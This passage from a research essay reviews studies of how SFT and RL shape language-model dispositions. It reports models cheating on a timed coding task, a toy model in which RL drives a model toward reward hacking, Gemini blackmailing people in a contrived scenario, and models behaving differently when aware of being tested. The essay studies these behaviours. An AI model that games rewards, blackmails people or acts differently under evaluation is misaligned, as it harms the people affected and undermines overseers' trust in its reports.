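Selection is another reason released models show little forgetting. Developers run these benchmarks during training and would probably not release a version that had forgotten a tenth of MMLU. Comparisons of released models therefore show how much forgetting developers tolerate, which may be less than their methods would cause without this selection.

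### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

The nearest equivalent for dispositions is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from June 2026. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the Gemini SFT data alone. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had been through all the later stages, including RL.

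In some tests, the model faced a dilemma and another AI model judged whether it made the wrong decision. Others measured how often it answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit, and the team counted how often it cheated. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users and searched the answers for unwanted behavior.

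The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested checkpoints from several open model families and found that the base models readily produced harmful text, whereas the instruction-tuned models reliably refused. These results support the claim that refusals arrive after pretraining, but the paper treats instruction tuning as a single step, so they don't support the claim that RL adds little.

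One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's safety RL might be weak, and that the tests might miss the properties RL does change. Another asked how much of the result came from pretraining and how much from SFT, which the comparison can't show.

Much SFT data consists of answers written by an earlier model. If that model had been through RL, its habits could enter the new one through SFT. An SFT-only Gemini could therefore show effects of RL without having gone through RL itself.

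### Did the reinforcement learning push against anything?

The simplest explanation for the stability is that Gemini's RL rarely rewarded the opposite conduct. The Gemini team did not test this, but *Value Drifts* (2025) supports it in open models. During SFT, these models took on the values expressed in the instruction data. Preference training on widely used datasets then barely changed those values, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same ones. When the preferred and rejected answers expressed sharply different values, the models' values did shift.

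RL that ignores a trait need not leave it exactly where it was. Geodesic Research's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) works through a simple case with three possible actions. Two of them, $A$ and $B$, earn the same reward $r$, and the third earns less. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their probabilities and $\bar r$ is the average reward, the update rule in the toy model implies

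$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=(p_A-p_B)(r-\bar r)$$

When two actions earn the same reward, RL makes the one that starts out more likely even more likely, because the model tries it more often and so gets rewarded for it more often. The effect stops once the model nearly always earns the full reward. For example, if solving a coding problem calmly and solving it in distress earn the same reward, RL would amplify whichever was more common at the start.

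If one action gets a higher reward, a good start only delays the model's move to that action. In another version, honest attempts get an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always gets 1. A model that rarely cheats at first learns to solve the tasks honestly, then moves to cheating as training continues. Geodesic Research stresses that this doesn't prove anything about real language models. It does suggest that the Gemini result depends on how hard and how long the company trained. In announcing its research agenda, Geodesic also argues that long RL for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment. The Gemini comparison doesn't rule that out for longer runs.

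### Removing examples and replacing them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from the same month, reports that deleting the SFT examples that show a bad trait often does a poor job of removing it, although this should work if SFT sets these traits.

The team studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. It doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarizes documents with that date. It blackmails people in a contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

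To find the source, they trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts the same but used answers from different teachers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original Olmo answers or with answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Pretraining alone therefore did not determine these two traits. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

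The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date, and in 540, one involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the date prompts, and keeping Gemini's answers on the rest, removed the date confusion. Doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. But deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

Google DeepMind's researchers say that neighboring behavior leaks in to fill the gap. The remaining Gemini answers still fit a character that doubts the date, while an Olmo answer that accepts the date contradicts it. This is close to the difference between decay and overwriting, and it agrees with the finding that 2% of contrary examples could turn a clerk away from the Charter. The comparison is not exact, because all the answers belonged to a single stage. The experiment shows what keeps a model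 from acquiring a trait, but nobody has shown that the same replacement would remove a trait the model already has.

Blackmail was also easier to introduce than date confusion. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, all involving refusals, made a model otherwise trained on Olmo's answers blackmail more often. The team calls these results preliminary. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it almost never identifies the opportunity.

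### What a stable average can hide

Harmon and colleagues follow each question through training, but the Gemini comparison reports rates, which don't show whether a model misbehaves in the same scenarios before and after RL. If a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 scenarios at both stages, its rate is 20% each time, even if it stopped misbehaving in 150 of the original scenarios and started in 150 others. For example, it might have stopped lying about medicine and started lying about its own code.

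The toy model gives a reason to take this seriously. If its dynamics applied to each scenario separately, RL would push a model toward always cheating in a scenario where it cheats 60% of the time, and toward never cheating in one where it cheats 40% of the time. The average cheating rate could stay level while the model's behavior within each scenario became much more rigid.

An item-by-item measure for dispositions would need a different correction for chance. Researchers would run every scenario many times on each model, then count the scenarios whose rates differ more between models than between two sets of runs on the same model. The Gemini team could do this with the models it already has.

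Rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with character. When Google DeepMind added positive traits to Gemini, the training sometimes made it worse at using tools, because the synthetic conversations contained no tool calls. A model that can't use a tool may invent an excuse that looks like a principled refusal. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) mentions evaluations in which Gemini behaved worse when it was aware of being tested, because it took the scenario for a test of strategy.

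### When the later data is unpublished

Comparing two checkpoints shows whether something changed, but explaining why requires knowing what the model trained on in between, and the companies behind Gemini, Llama and Qwen don't publish all of that data. If Gemini cheats at the same rate after RL, the RL may have rewarded cheating without raising the rate, which would be strong evidence of durability. It may also have punished cheating without lowering the rate. Or it may have contained no opportunity to cheat, in which case the unchanged rate is no evidence of durability. Similarly, Llama's lost answers about culture could be due to decay or to post-training data that contradicted them.

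The name of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage reduced the variety of OLMo 2's stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, cutting variety by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. Most developers don't release the intermediate checkpoints needed for such a comparison. Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes its whole post-training pipeline, and this let the interpretability company Goodfire investigate which examples cause unwanted behavior and whether developers can correct it without undoing improvements elsewhere.

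With those limits, the results from production models agree fairly well with the controlled experiments. Most tested facts survive ordinary post-training, and some that seem lost are suppressed. Gemini's dispositions stayed level through RL, much as the effects planted in OpenAI's midtraining experiment persisted on multiple-choice scenarios. Behavior changed when later data favored different conduct, as in the strong preference data of *Value Drifts* or in OpenAI's RL on beneficial traits.

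The findings on blackmail are harder to reconcile. Kutasov and colleagues traced it in Claude mostly to pretraining, while in Gemini it depended on who wrote the SFT answers. Both accounts could be right. Claude's harmlessness training was mostly chat, so it may not have changed how Claude acts as an agent. The team that studied Gemini thinks the SFT answers taught the model to take on roles readily, and that it did so in the blackmail scenario, which reads like a thriller.
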